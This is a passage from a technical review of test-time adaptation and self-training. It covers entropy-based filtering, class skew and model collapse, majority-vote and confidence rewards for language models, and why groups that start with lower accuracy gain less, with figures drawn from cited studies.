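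Lee and colleagues compared entropy with accuracy on Waterbirds. They took the group where the model did worst and divided its images into four ranges by entropy quartile. The model was least accurate on the images in the lowest-entropy range. In this group, a filter that keeps the most confident predictions therefore selects the range with the highest proportion of mistakes.

They then made heat maps of extremely confident predictions with Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction. The marked regions lay mainly on the bird when the prediction was correct and more on the background when it was wrong. These heat maps are individual examples, but they fit the explanation that the background produced the confident mistakes.

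The quartile result comes from one group in one dataset, and entropy works much better as a filter on noisy images. Lee and colleagues also used the model before adaptation to sort 50,000 heavily noisy ImageNet pictures by entropy. Their counts imply that the model was right on about 46% of the 6,392 low-entropy pictures and about 11% of the others. Entropy separated right predictions from wrong ones fairly well, but more than half of those that passed were still wrong. DeYO, the method they propose, therefore keeps the entropy filter in most settings and adds a check on whether the prediction depends on the object's shape.

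Low entropy can look safer than it is. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) compares models retrained on 2,000 images of either low or high entropy. Training on low-entropy images gave a loss of 0.56 on the source data and 0.80 on the target data, while training on high-entropy images gave 2.51 and 0.34. The low-entropy images were evidently closer to the source data, and the model learned less about the target data from them.

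Favouring target images that resemble the source data could be a particular problem when the source data contain a spurious correlation. If most waterbirds in the source data appear on water, the target images that most resemble them will also show waterbirds on water. An entropy filter would then tend to discard images in which the bird and background don't match, which removes evidence against the correlation. The exceptions would be images where the background is strong enough to produce a confident mistake, and these add false evidence for the correlation.

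### Later tests of entropy as a filter

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions that passed each filter with the true labels. The percentages below are calculated from its figures. Office-Home contains pictures of objects in four styles, including clip art and product photographs.

| Share of selected predictions that were right | EATA | SAR |
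|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 68% | 62% |
| Office-Home | 49% | 59% |
| Corrupted ImageNet pictures | 60% | 63% |

The coloured digits are the most revealing case, because their spurious correlation reverses. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, and colour matches the class in 80% of training images but only 10% of target images. Average accuracy on these digits was 61% with EATA and 58% with SAR, so the predictions that passed the filters were only slightly more accurate than the rest. DeYO's extra check does not remove the problem on every dataset. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it used 28% of the images and predicted little more than half of those correctly (15% of the dataset).

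Nguyen and colleagues also modified EATA to reverse the update for some confident predictions, raising the entropy of those that closely resembled the running average of earlier predictions. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 62.3% on the coloured digits and from 52.3% to 55.7% on Office-Home. These gains suggest that low entropy does not reliably identify good examples to learn from.

Filters can also reject useful images. Yi, Deng and colleagues (2025) noticed in *POEM* that some images start above the entropy threshold but fall below it once the model has adapted. Earlier methods reject these images and never reconsider them. POEM repeats the selection on each batch so that it can learn from them too, and it outperformed earlier methods on corrupted ImageNet images. This result supports using more of the data, but it does not show that the newly confident predictions are correct, because the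 update is designed to lower entropy. OSTTA, one of the methods in the 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues, instead discards images whose confidence falls after adaptation.

In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) argue that entropy minimisation itself is at fault and that no filter can fix it. When they ran Tent on only the lowest-entropy part of the data, using a hand-tuned threshold, accuracy rose briefly but still fell until the model collapsed. Their alternative gives the model an extra "don't know" option and limits how far its overall uncertainty can move from that of the source model. This addresses unlimited growth in confidence, but it offers less protection if the source model was already certain for the wrong reason, because that model sets the reference point.

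The premise can fail in language models too. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Corrupting the pictures turned 168 right answers into wrong ones, and on these questions the model ranked its wrong answer above the right one by an average margin of 0.258. Making the model more confident would strengthen these mistakes. Learning from many correct predictions usually improves the borderline ones, but this helps less here because option A means something different in every question, while a bird classifier's "waterbird" label means the same thing for every image. The study measured confidence but did not run an entropy update, so the harm is predicted, not observed.

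As a second check on reliability, *MIRA* (2026) proposes making small random changes to the classifier and trusting a prediction less if it changes as a result. With changes of moderate size, this reduced unjustified confidence while preserving most predictions. The check should catch confident but fragile predictions, but a prediction based on a strong background feature may well be stable under such changes, and would then pass both this check and the entropy filter.

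## How frequent classes and answers take over

Updates that strengthen a model's predictions can favour the classes it already predicts most often. A classifier that labels too many tissue samples normal may label every sample normal after enough updates. Language models trained on their own most common answers can fail in much the same way.

Prediction skew means that a model predicts some classes too often and others too rarely. It is different from unfairness between groups. A class is what the model predicts, such as "tumour", while a group is who or what the prediction is about, such as patients over 70 or waterbirds on land.

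When a class is more common in one group, a skew against that class harms that group more. Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 patients in group A and 50 of 1,000 in group B, and a skew towards "healthy" lowers the share of cases the model detects from 80% to 40% in both groups. Missed cases rise from 40 to 120 in group A and from 10 to 30 in group B, so group A has 80 of the 100 additional missed cases. The true-positive rates remain equal, so the model would still pass that half of the equalised-odds test.

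Group harm can also occur without any skew. Suppose a classifier uses only the background to label 400 bird pictures, 100 for each combination of bird type and background. It predicts 200 waterbirds and 200 landbirds, which matches the true numbers, but it mislabels all 200 pictures in which the background doesn't match the bird.

### How clusters of features merge

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to a skew that exists before adaptation starts. They call it "prediction bias", and their explanation runs as follows:

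1. Training on labelled data gathers the features of each class into a compact cluster. The classifier's decision boundary runs between the clusters.
2. A dataset shift, such as a different scanner or tissue stain, moves the features. Some clusters drift towards their neighbours and partly cross the boundary, which stays where it was.
3. The class on the far side absorbs these examples, so the model predicts it too often.
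4. Entropy minimisation makes the predictions more confident by changing the features, usually through the normalisation layers alone. Similar images receive similar gradients, so the update tightens the merged cluster as a whole instead of separating the two classes within it.
5. More borderline examples move to the dominant class, and the next update starts from a stronger skew. In the worst case this continues until the model predicts one class for everything.

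They tested this on WILDSCamelyon, a set of 455,954 small images of breast tissue from five hospitals, and on ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions. In WILDSCamelyon, a model has to classify each image as normal or tumour. The table compares the true class shares with those predicted by models trained on images from Hospital 2 or on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
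|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before adaptation, the model predicted "tumour" for only 15.0% of the images from Hospital 5, although 50.4% showed one, so it missed at least 70% of the tumours. After adaptation, it missed all of them. In the foggy pictures, the model probably mistook fog for the steam around a geyser. The networks used group normalisation, so new batch statistics can't explain these collapses.

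At Hospital 4, however, the same update reduced the skew. A small calculation shows how both outcomes are possible. Suppose adaptation changes only one number, a shift that moves every image's score towards "normal" or "tumour". In a gradient step on the entropy, each image pushes this shift towards its own predicted class in proportion to |a|p(1 − p), as in the linear classifier. If we use invented logits of 4 for images predicted normal (98% confidence) and 1 for those predicted tumour (73%), the factors are 0.071 and 0.197.

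| Share predicted normal | Total push towards normal | Total push towards tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 85.0% | 0.060 | 0.029 |

In the first row, the less confident minority has more influence, and the shift moves towards "tumour" until the two pushes balance. In the second row, the majority is large enough to outweigh the minority, so the shift moves towards "normal". The tumour predictions come closer to the boundary, where their push fades to zero, and then cross it, after which every image pushes towards "normal". With these logits, the outcome changes when about 74% of the images are predicted normal. The threshold for a real network would depend on how confident it is in each class.

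Average results can hide such failures. Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, from 87.4% to 87.9%. But on a substantial fraction of the pairs, balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, the score for predicting a single class. For example, the average would still be 87.9% if Tent had scored 50% on four of the 20 pairs and 97.4% on the other 16.

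Average changes were also small on the other three medical datasets that Nielen and colleagues tested. With the same type of network, Tent raised balanced accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on tissue images from four kinds of cancer, and lowered it from 59.4% to 58.8% on mammograms. On brain scans, where a smaller three-dimensional network had to distinguish three kinds of tumour, balanced accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.3%.

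A variant of entropy minimisation that gives each predicted class equal influence avoided collapse on every hospital pair. This is the strongest evidence that skew causes the collapse and doesn't merely precede it.

### Early gains and late failure

An update that helps at first can fail if it runs for too long. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent for 50,000 steps on several collections of corrupted ImageNet pictures. They tracked the pictures' embeddings, the internal features the network uses for its final classification. Accuracy rose and then fell, but in more than 98% of cases the embeddings formed tighter clusters during both phases.

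The position of the clusters changed between the phases. During the rise, they stayed close to the average embeddings of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and tighter clustering went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). During the fall, they drifted away, and larger drifts went with larger drops in accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). Tightening therefore helps only while the clusters stay where the classifier can label them correctly.

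Press and colleagues also tested whether the gains depend on predictions that are already right. On moderately noisy pictures, adaptation raised accuracy on separate pictures by 12.38%. When they removed every picture that the model initially classified correctly, accuracy still rose by 10.50%. Removing every picture whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses left a gain of 7.88%.

Models can evidently improve without correct pseudo-labels. A likely reason is that pictures of the same class tend to move together even when their predicted labels are wrong, which can bring other pictures of that class to the right side of the boundary. Moving together does harm when a cluster already contains two classes.

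The two studies describe different risks. In Nielen and colleagues' study, the model started with a severe skew and, on foggy pictures, collapsed within a few hundred batches. In Press and colleagues' study, a sound adaptation deteriorated over a long run. Stopping early protects well against the second risk but less well against the first.

Press and colleagues also used their account to estimate accuracy without labels. Adaptation changes many predictions when the images start in poorly formed clusters, so many changes suggest low initial accuracy. Their method counts the changes among 1,000 images and gives more weight to initially confident predictions. Across 23 datasets, its estimates were wrong by 5.75 percentage points on average. It estimates accuracy for a whole dataset, so it would not reveal a small group whose predictions had become worse.

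### More accuracy and more skew at once

Collapse is the extreme case, but skew can also grow while average accuracy rises. Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, counted how often a model predicted each class on 10,000 CIFAR-100-C pictures with heavy noise, 100 per class. The range in the table is the count for the most often predicted class minus the count for the least often predicted. In the last two columns, pictures of the same class tended to arrive together.

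| | Range, random order | Accuracy | Range, similar pictures together | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 956 | 27.0% | 956 | 27.0% |
| New statistics only | 122 | 58.0% | 130 | 56.7% |
| New statistics and entropy step | 270 | 62.2% | 469 | 57.1% |

On clean pictures the range was only 46, so the noise caused most of the source model's skew. New normalisation statistics, averaged over successive batches, removed most of the skew, but the entropy step partly restored it. When the pictures arrived in random order, the entropy step added 4.2 percentage points of accuracy and more than doubled the range. When similar pictures arrived together, it added only 0.4 points and more than tripled the range. Skew also limits how much accuracy can improve on rarely predicted classes, since a model that predicts a class 30 times can correctly label at most 30 of that class's 100 pictures.

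Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to differences in confidence. Some classes start with lower entropy, the update strengthens them, and the more skewed predictions then direct the next update. Giving less weight to frequently predicted classes reduced the range in random order to 122 and raised accuracy to 63.9%, so the gain did not require the extra skew.

Filtering can make this worse. Zhao and colleagues tested EATA's entropy filter together with its weighting on corrupted ImageNet images. When the images came in random order, this method reached 44.3% accuracy against Tent's 42.7%. When images of the same class tended to arrive together, its accuracy fell to 17.4% against Tent's 26.0%, because selecting images with confident predictions also selects the classes that are easiest for the model.

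Some failures on uneven data come from the new batch statistics rather than the entropy step. In frames from real videos, similar images follow one another and some classes are rare. The source model was 74.0% accurate on these frames. Using new batch statistics alone reduced accuracy to 51.4%, and Tent, which adds the entropy step, was 51.7% accurate.

### When some classes are absent

A camera in a nature reserve may photograph only a few species for weeks, although its model can recognise hundreds. In *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues studied how adapting to such data affects the missing classes. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and adapted it to noisy digits using only images of the digit 5. Accuracy across all ten digits rose and then declined, while the features of other digits moved towards those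 of the 5. Adaptation remained stable when all ten digits were present.

One mathematical analysis follows the shift parameter β in a normalisation layer. Once one class dominates the predictions, each step of entropy minimisation moves β in the direction that raises that class's score. Because all inputs share β, that class's score also rises for images of other classes. If the rest of the network responds to β in a fixed, linear way, the direction never changes and the drift accumulates.

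Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that the dominant class's score always rises the most. Their inequality guarantees this only if no other class's score is more sensitive to β, so the result is better read as a tendency.

In a larger experiment, they adapted models to corrupted ImageNet pictures from 100 of the 1,000 classes and tested them on all 1,000. Tent's accuracy averaged 23.7% over the run, against 18.0% without adaptation, but it varied widely between corruptions and over time. On pictures with altered contrast, it peaked at about 19% but averaged 4.9%, below the unadapted model's 5.4%. Correcting the scores for estimated class frequencies during the update raised Tent's overall average to 34.4%, which supports the diagnosis.

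An operator without labels may be able to see a collapse coming. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues tracked two properties of the features as a network adapted to noisy pictures. Redundancy measures how strongly the different features correlate with one another. For inequity, they average the features of a batch and give the result to the classifier, which should be undecided about such a mixture. If it assigns probability p(c) to each of C classes, then

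inequity = ln C + Σ p(c) log p(c)

This is zero when the classifier is completely undecided and ln C when it is certain of one class.

Inequity and redundancy both started higher under severe noise than under moderate noise. Under moderate noise, both stayed stable and adaptation worked. Inequity gives the earlier warning of collapse because, under severe noise, it grew faster and faster early in the run, while redundancy stayed steady until the collapse and then rose sharply.

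A batch that really contains mostly one class would also raise inequity. Niu and colleagues avoid this in SAR², their extension of SAR, by storing average features for each predicted class and penalising redundancy and inequity among those averages. In one test with uneven classes, SAR² was 21.9 percentage points more accurate than SAR.

### Language models that reward their own answers

A language model's answers to a question can become skewed in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with higher rewards. The reward normally depends on a known correct answer. In 2025, several research groups instead based it on the agreement among the model's answers or on the model's confidence in them.

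In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based the reward on agreement between a model's answers. For each question, their method samples 64 answers, takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, and gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. They trained and tested on the same questions, without using the correct answers in training. The questions came from three mathematics tests (AIME, AMC and MATH-500) and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

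| Accuracy before → after | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains were large, apart from one small loss. After training, the Qwen model's single answers were more accurate on average than a majority vote among the original model's answers, so the model did more than learn to reproduce that vote. Gains were smaller on harder questions. A smaller Qwen model improved by 45.4 percentage points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 16.8 points on the hardest.

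Confidence can also serve as the reward. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy averaged over the words and symbols of a response. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 50.2% to 57.7%. Rewarding only correct formatting of the answer raised it to 52.8%, so about a third of the gain may have come from formatting. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on confidence alone matched or outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples.

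### A wrong answer with 60% of the samples

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how a majority reward changes the probability of the most common answer. If that probability is p, then fully optimising for the reward changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β here is the strength of a penalty for departing from the current model. Each round multiplies the odds of the common answer by e^(1/β), whether or not it is correct.

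Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics question is 15, but a model answers 12 in 60% of samples and 15 in 30%. With β = 1, the odds of answering 12 start at 1.5 and grow by a factor of 2.718 each round.

| Round | 12 (wrong) | 15 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

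Actual training usually moves the model only part of the way in each round, so it takes longer, but it reaches the same endpoint as long as 12 keeps winning the vote. With 64 samples, 15 would win the first vote less than 1% of the time. The majority answer was wrong from the start, and training removes the 30% of samples that were right, along with the disagreement that could have alerted a user. If the correct answer had started at 60%, training would have made the model almost always right by the same arithmetic. Much of the benefit comes from cases like this.

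Experiments on single questions support this account. He et al. trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using confidence as the reward. For 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong majority answer often does little damage, because most rewards can still be correct. When they began training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The wrong answers were so varied that most differed from the wrong majority and correctly received zero. However, a high share of correct rewards doesn't guarantee a useful update on a given question. If 17% of the samples give the same wrong answer and 5% give the right one, 78% of the rewards can be correct even though the only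 rewarded answer is wrong.

Later work mostly accepts that popular wrong answers are a problem. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer's share of the votes grows from round to round. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. That should exclude many answers that win by chance, but a wrong answer with 60% of the samples could still be rewarded.

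### How long the gains last

On larger training sets, the gains eventually reverse. He et al. trained the small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a majority reward. At first it matched or exceeded a model trained on the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly all the settings they tried eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

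Different rewards led to different failures. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each added word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one experiment, nearly all of the 32 training problems had a wrong majority answer at the start. The model became confident in those wrong answers but still improved on two separate mathematics tests. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. So an update can strengthen errors on the problems it uses and still improve performance on others, much as adapting on misclassified pictures improved accuracy on separate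 ones.

None of the language-model studies cited here measured differences between demographic groups or dialects. They mostly used mathematics, science and programming questions, and reported accuracy by test or difficulty. If a model's most common answer were wrong more often for questions written in one dialect, a majority reward would probably entrench more errors for speakers of that dialect, even if average accuracy rose.

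## Why groups that start with lower accuracy gain less

Adaptation can help some groups much more than others, even when every class is equally common. A model produces worse pseudo-labels for groups where it starts with lower accuracy, so it learns from more of its own mistakes on those groups. All groups also share the same batch statistics and parameters, which may suit the largest group better than the rest.

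### Better pseudo-labels for groups that start ahead

*The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) studies semi-supervised learning, where developers train a model on a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one, using the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled data. A model trained only on the labelled data is more accurate for some groups than for others. Further training helps the groups for which its pseudo-labels are mostly right, but reinforces its errors on groups for which it is inaccurate.

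Their mathematical version simplifies the procedure to two rounds. A first model learns from N_L labelled examples and assigns pseudo-labels to N_U others. A second model then learns from all N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the second model's error rate is at most

e·N_U/N + u + √(2 log(4/δ)/N)

Here e is the first model's error rate, so the first term is the share of all labels that are wrong. The term u measures how uncertain the pseudo-labels are, and is zero if each one is a single class. The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Unlabelled data therefore reduce sampling error but add wrong labels.

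Suppose two groups each have 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples. At δ = 0.05, using all 10,000 examples instead of only the labelled ones lowers the bound's sampling term from 0.296 to 0.030, a reduction of 0.266. If the first model has an error rate of 10% on group A, wrong pseudo-labels add 0.099 back to the bound, leaving 63% of the reduction. If its error rate on group B is 28%, they add back 0.277, and the bound gets slightly worse. The two effects cancel at an error rate of about 27%.

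An upper limit on error cannot prove that group B loses. Zhu and colleagues also derive a lower limit, which implies that a model fitting its pseudo-labels closely repeats most of their mistakes. But the proof assumes that the second model is no more likely to differ from a wrong pseudo-label than from a right one. This assumption can fail, since self-training corrected four times as many predictions as it made wrong in Chen and colleagues' coloured-digit experiment.

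### Measuring who benefits

To compare groups, Zhu and colleagues define a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with unlabelled data − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with all true labels − starting accuracy)

Here, a group "gains less" if it gets a smaller share of the improvement that true labels would have given. We express this share as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the unlabelled data helped as much as labelling all of it would have, and a negative ratio means that the group lost accuracy. A group that goes from 90% to 94%, when true labels would have given 95%, has a ratio of 0.8. A group that goes from 50% to 60%, when true labels would have given 90%, has a ratio of only 0.25, although it gained more percentage points.

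The researchers tested three semi-supervised methods on two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and three of text (Yahoo! Answers, AG News and Jigsaw Toxicity). Classes with higher starting accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, even when all classes were the same size. On CIFAR-100, they trained the models to recognise 20 broad categories and measured accuracy on the 100 finer classes within them. Some of these finer classes had negative ratios. When CIFAR-10 had only 150 labels, spread unevenly over its ten classes, one method lowered accuracy for two classes and another for four.

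Jigsaw Toxicity, the dataset with demographic identities, labels each comment as toxic or non-toxic and lists the identities it mentions, which may not be the writer's own. The table gives benefit ratios as percentages. "Balanced" means that every group had equal weight in both the labelled and the unlabelled data.

| Identity mentioned | 400 labels, unbalanced | 400 labels, balanced | More labels, balanced |
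|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, toxic | 24.7 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Black, toxic | 21.8 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Latin, toxic | 28.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| White, toxic | −9.6 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Asian, non-toxic | 27.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Black, non-toxic | −8.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Latin, non-toxic | −13.8 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| White, non-toxic | 29.5 | −7.4 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation | 19.3 | 15.3 | 7.6 |

Three of the eight groups lost accuracy in the unbalanced setting. One of them, toxic comments that mention white people, was the largest group in the dataset, so the groups that lose accuracy are not always minorities. Which groups gain and which lose also changes from column to column. Each balanced group had only about 142 test comments, so a handful of comments can noticeably change a ratio. The clearer result is that the spread across groups narrowed with balancing and more labels. However, balancing the unlabelled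 data this way requires knowing its labels, so it isn't a practical remedy.

Zhu and colleagues found that groups that started with low accuracy often gained too. They suggest that real methods do better than the two-round analysis predicts because these methods repeatedly replace the pseudo-labels as the model improves. Groups lost accuracy most often when labels were few and unevenly spread.

### Results from 2025

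Newer experiments have had mixed results. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, simulated predicting numbers for two groups. A fixed "teacher" model, accurate on group A but biased on group B, provided pseudo-labels for 1,000 examples, and a second model was trained on these and 20 true labels. On group B, which made up a fifth of the data, the second model did worse than one trained on the 20 true labels alone. In a test on estimating age from photographs, pseudo-labels could also do more harm than good when the teacher had been trained on few younger faces.

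*Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for the group that started with lower accuracy. The researchers began with a gender classifier that was right on 97.9% of men and 48.6% of women in a mostly Asian set of test photographs. They updated it on unlabelled photographs from FairFace, a collection balanced across seven racial groups. Plain pseudo-labelling raised accuracy for women to between 54.1% and 65.4%, depending on the set-up. In the best of these runs, accuracy for men fell to 93.5%.

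The choice of unlabelled faces strongly affected the results. When they were all of Black people, accuracy for women fell to 43.7% and accuracy for men rose to 99.1%. When they were all of East Asian women, accuracy for women rose to 74.6%. Starting accuracy on the test set was the same each time, so it could not have predicted these outcomes by itself. Gender is both the class and the group here, so simply labelling more faces female raises accuracy for women and lowers it for men. The figures therefore reflect both the quality of the pseudo-labels and any skew towards predicting one gender.

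### What carries over when there are no labels

Semi-supervised learning is similar enough to test-time adaptation for the same basic mechanism to apply. In Zhu and colleagues' framework, the unlabelled part of the loss becomes entropy minimisation if the method doesn't alter the images. In both settings, then, a group on which the model makes many confident mistakes provides a poor training signal for that group. The risk should be greater without labelled data, because no part of the loss then moves the model towards known correct answers.

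The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to Tent. The bound allows the second model to fit any set of labels, including wrong ones. Tent changes few parameters and usually processes each image once, so it has far less capacity to memorise a particular group's wrong labels, though it can still shift predictions for the whole group in the wrong direction.

A dataset shift may also change how the groups rank by accuracy. Zhu and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, so a group with low accuracy on labelled data also has poor pseudo-labels. After a shift, the relevant accuracy is that on the target data. For example, a new camera may most affect a group for which the model was accurate in training.

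### One mean for two groups

Normalising with batch statistics can affect groups differently before any gradient step. Suppose an internal feature has mean 0 across 90% of the images in a batch and mean 2 across the other 10%, with variance 1 within each group. The batch mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The batch variance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.36, where the 1 comes from variation within the groups and the remaining 0.36 from the distance between their means. The standard deviation is 1.166. After normalisation, the majority's mean is (0 − 0.2)/1.166 = −0.17 and the minority's is (2 − 0.2)/1.166 = 1.54.

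Normalisation shifts and rescales every image's value in the same way, so it doesn't mix the groups. The displacement does harm when later layers depend on values being centred on zero. Suppose each group contains two equally common classes, one centred 0.8 above the group's mean and the other 0.8 below it, each with a Gaussian spread of 0.6. The network tells the classes apart by whether the normalised value is above zero.

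| Error rate | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics, trained on data like the minority's | 48.9% | 9.1% | 44.9% |
| Stored statistics, trained on data like the majority's | 9.1% | 48.9% | 13.1% |
| New statistics from the mixed batch | 10.3% | 47.6% | 14.1% |
| Separate statistics for each group | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The first row could describe a model trained in daylight that receives a batch of mostly night pictures. New statistics cut its average error from 44.9% to 14.1%, but they raise the error on daylight pictures, the group that started with higher accuracy, from 9.1% to 47.6%. In the second row, the minority is the unfamiliar group, and new statistics barely change its error. So when a model adapts through batch statistics, a group's share of the batch can matter more than its starting accuracy.

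The same displacement is useful when it carries information about the class. If the 10% are tumour images and the feature responds to tumours, the classifier needs the gap between −0.17 and 1.54. Separate statistics would erase that gap by centring both groups on zero. A batch that shows only one class also loses class information, because subtracting the batch mean removes what the images have in common. On CIFAR-100-C, Zhao and colleagues found that new batch statistics raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 64.3% when images arrived in random order. When images of the same class tended to arrive together, accuracy fell to 27.3%. Averaging the statistics over successive batches restored it to 63.5%.

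The feature values alone don't reveal which case applies. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) notes that using separate statistics for each source of data requires knowing where each input came from. *Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (2021) reports that, even for a single unfamiliar source, new statistics reduced the mismatch with the training data but disturbed the features that separate the classes, and accuracy fell on all three benchmarks it tested.

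In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested batches that mixed 15 kinds of image corruption. Computing one new set of statistics for the whole batch raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 57.4% to 62.0% but lowered it on ImageNet pictures from 25.6% to 18.7%. Their own method reached 71.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 29.2% on the ImageNet pictures. It clusters images with similar features in each layer, computes statistics for each cluster and blends them with the stored statistics, giving the stored ones 80% of the weight. The stored statistics matter because a small cluster may contain only a few classes, and subtracting the cluster's own mean would then remove information about those classes.

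### Does the majority control the update?

A general argument for expecting adaptation to harm small groups has three premises:

1. All groups share the parameters that the update changes.
2. The majority supplies most of the gradient.
3. The change that improves predictions for the majority makes them worse for the minority.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) describes a related problem in ordinary labelled training. Minimising average loss can produce a model with high overall accuracy but low accuracy for minority groups, such as a speech recogniser that works poorly for people with minority accents. These users may then stop using the system, which makes their group an even smaller part of the next training set.

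Tent applies the same scales and shifts to every image, so each image's influence on them affects the predictions for the others. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) shows how strong this effect can be. Over 50 rounds of Tent on CIFAR-10-C, the model became less confident in its original prediction for a growing number of images. The loss pushes that confidence up for each image, but the influence of the other images outweighed it. This often helps, because a drop in confidence is a fairly good sign that the original prediction was wrong. But the same pressure could overturn a correct prediction for an unusual image.

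The majority's share of the gradient depends on confidence as well as numbers. With the step sizes for a linear two-class classifier, and equal feature values, a batch of 90 majority and 10 minority images gives these shares:

| Confidence on majority | Confidence on minority | Minority's share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 99.97% | 82% | 90% |
| 99.3% | 82% | 43% |
| 82% | 55% | 2% |

A minority group that makes up a tenth of the images can supply nearly all of the gradient if the model predicts the others with near-certainty. This doesn't necessarily help the minority, because its own images drive a harmful update if their pseudo-labels are wrong. The minority has almost no influence when the model assigns nearly equal probability to each class for its images.

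Conflict between the groups is the premise most likely to fail. The condition for a harmful update in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* can test it if we measure the gap between classes only within the minority. Take birds on their usual background as the majority, with a core feature of ±0.5 and a spurious feature of ±0.8, both with the sign of the correct class. In the minority, the spurious feature has the opposite sign. The difference between the minority's class means is then +1.0 for the core feature and −1.6 for the spurious one. A correct prediction on a majority image scores

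0.5 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 1.6 = −0.78

so learning from it makes the minority's classes harder to tell apart. The majority can therefore harm the minority even when all its pseudo-labels are right. If the core feature were 0.8 and the spurious one 0.5, the score would be +0.78, and the same update would help both groups.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence of conflict in real networks. When batches mixed different corruptions, the gradients from those corruptions conflicted and did not stabilise, whereas with one corruption at a time they stabilised after about 1,000 steps. Adding an entropy-based update to the new statistics raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and slightly reduced it on the mixed data. The result supports the idea that groups push the model in conflicting directions, but not that the largest group dominates, because the groups here were types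 of corruption and none was a majority.

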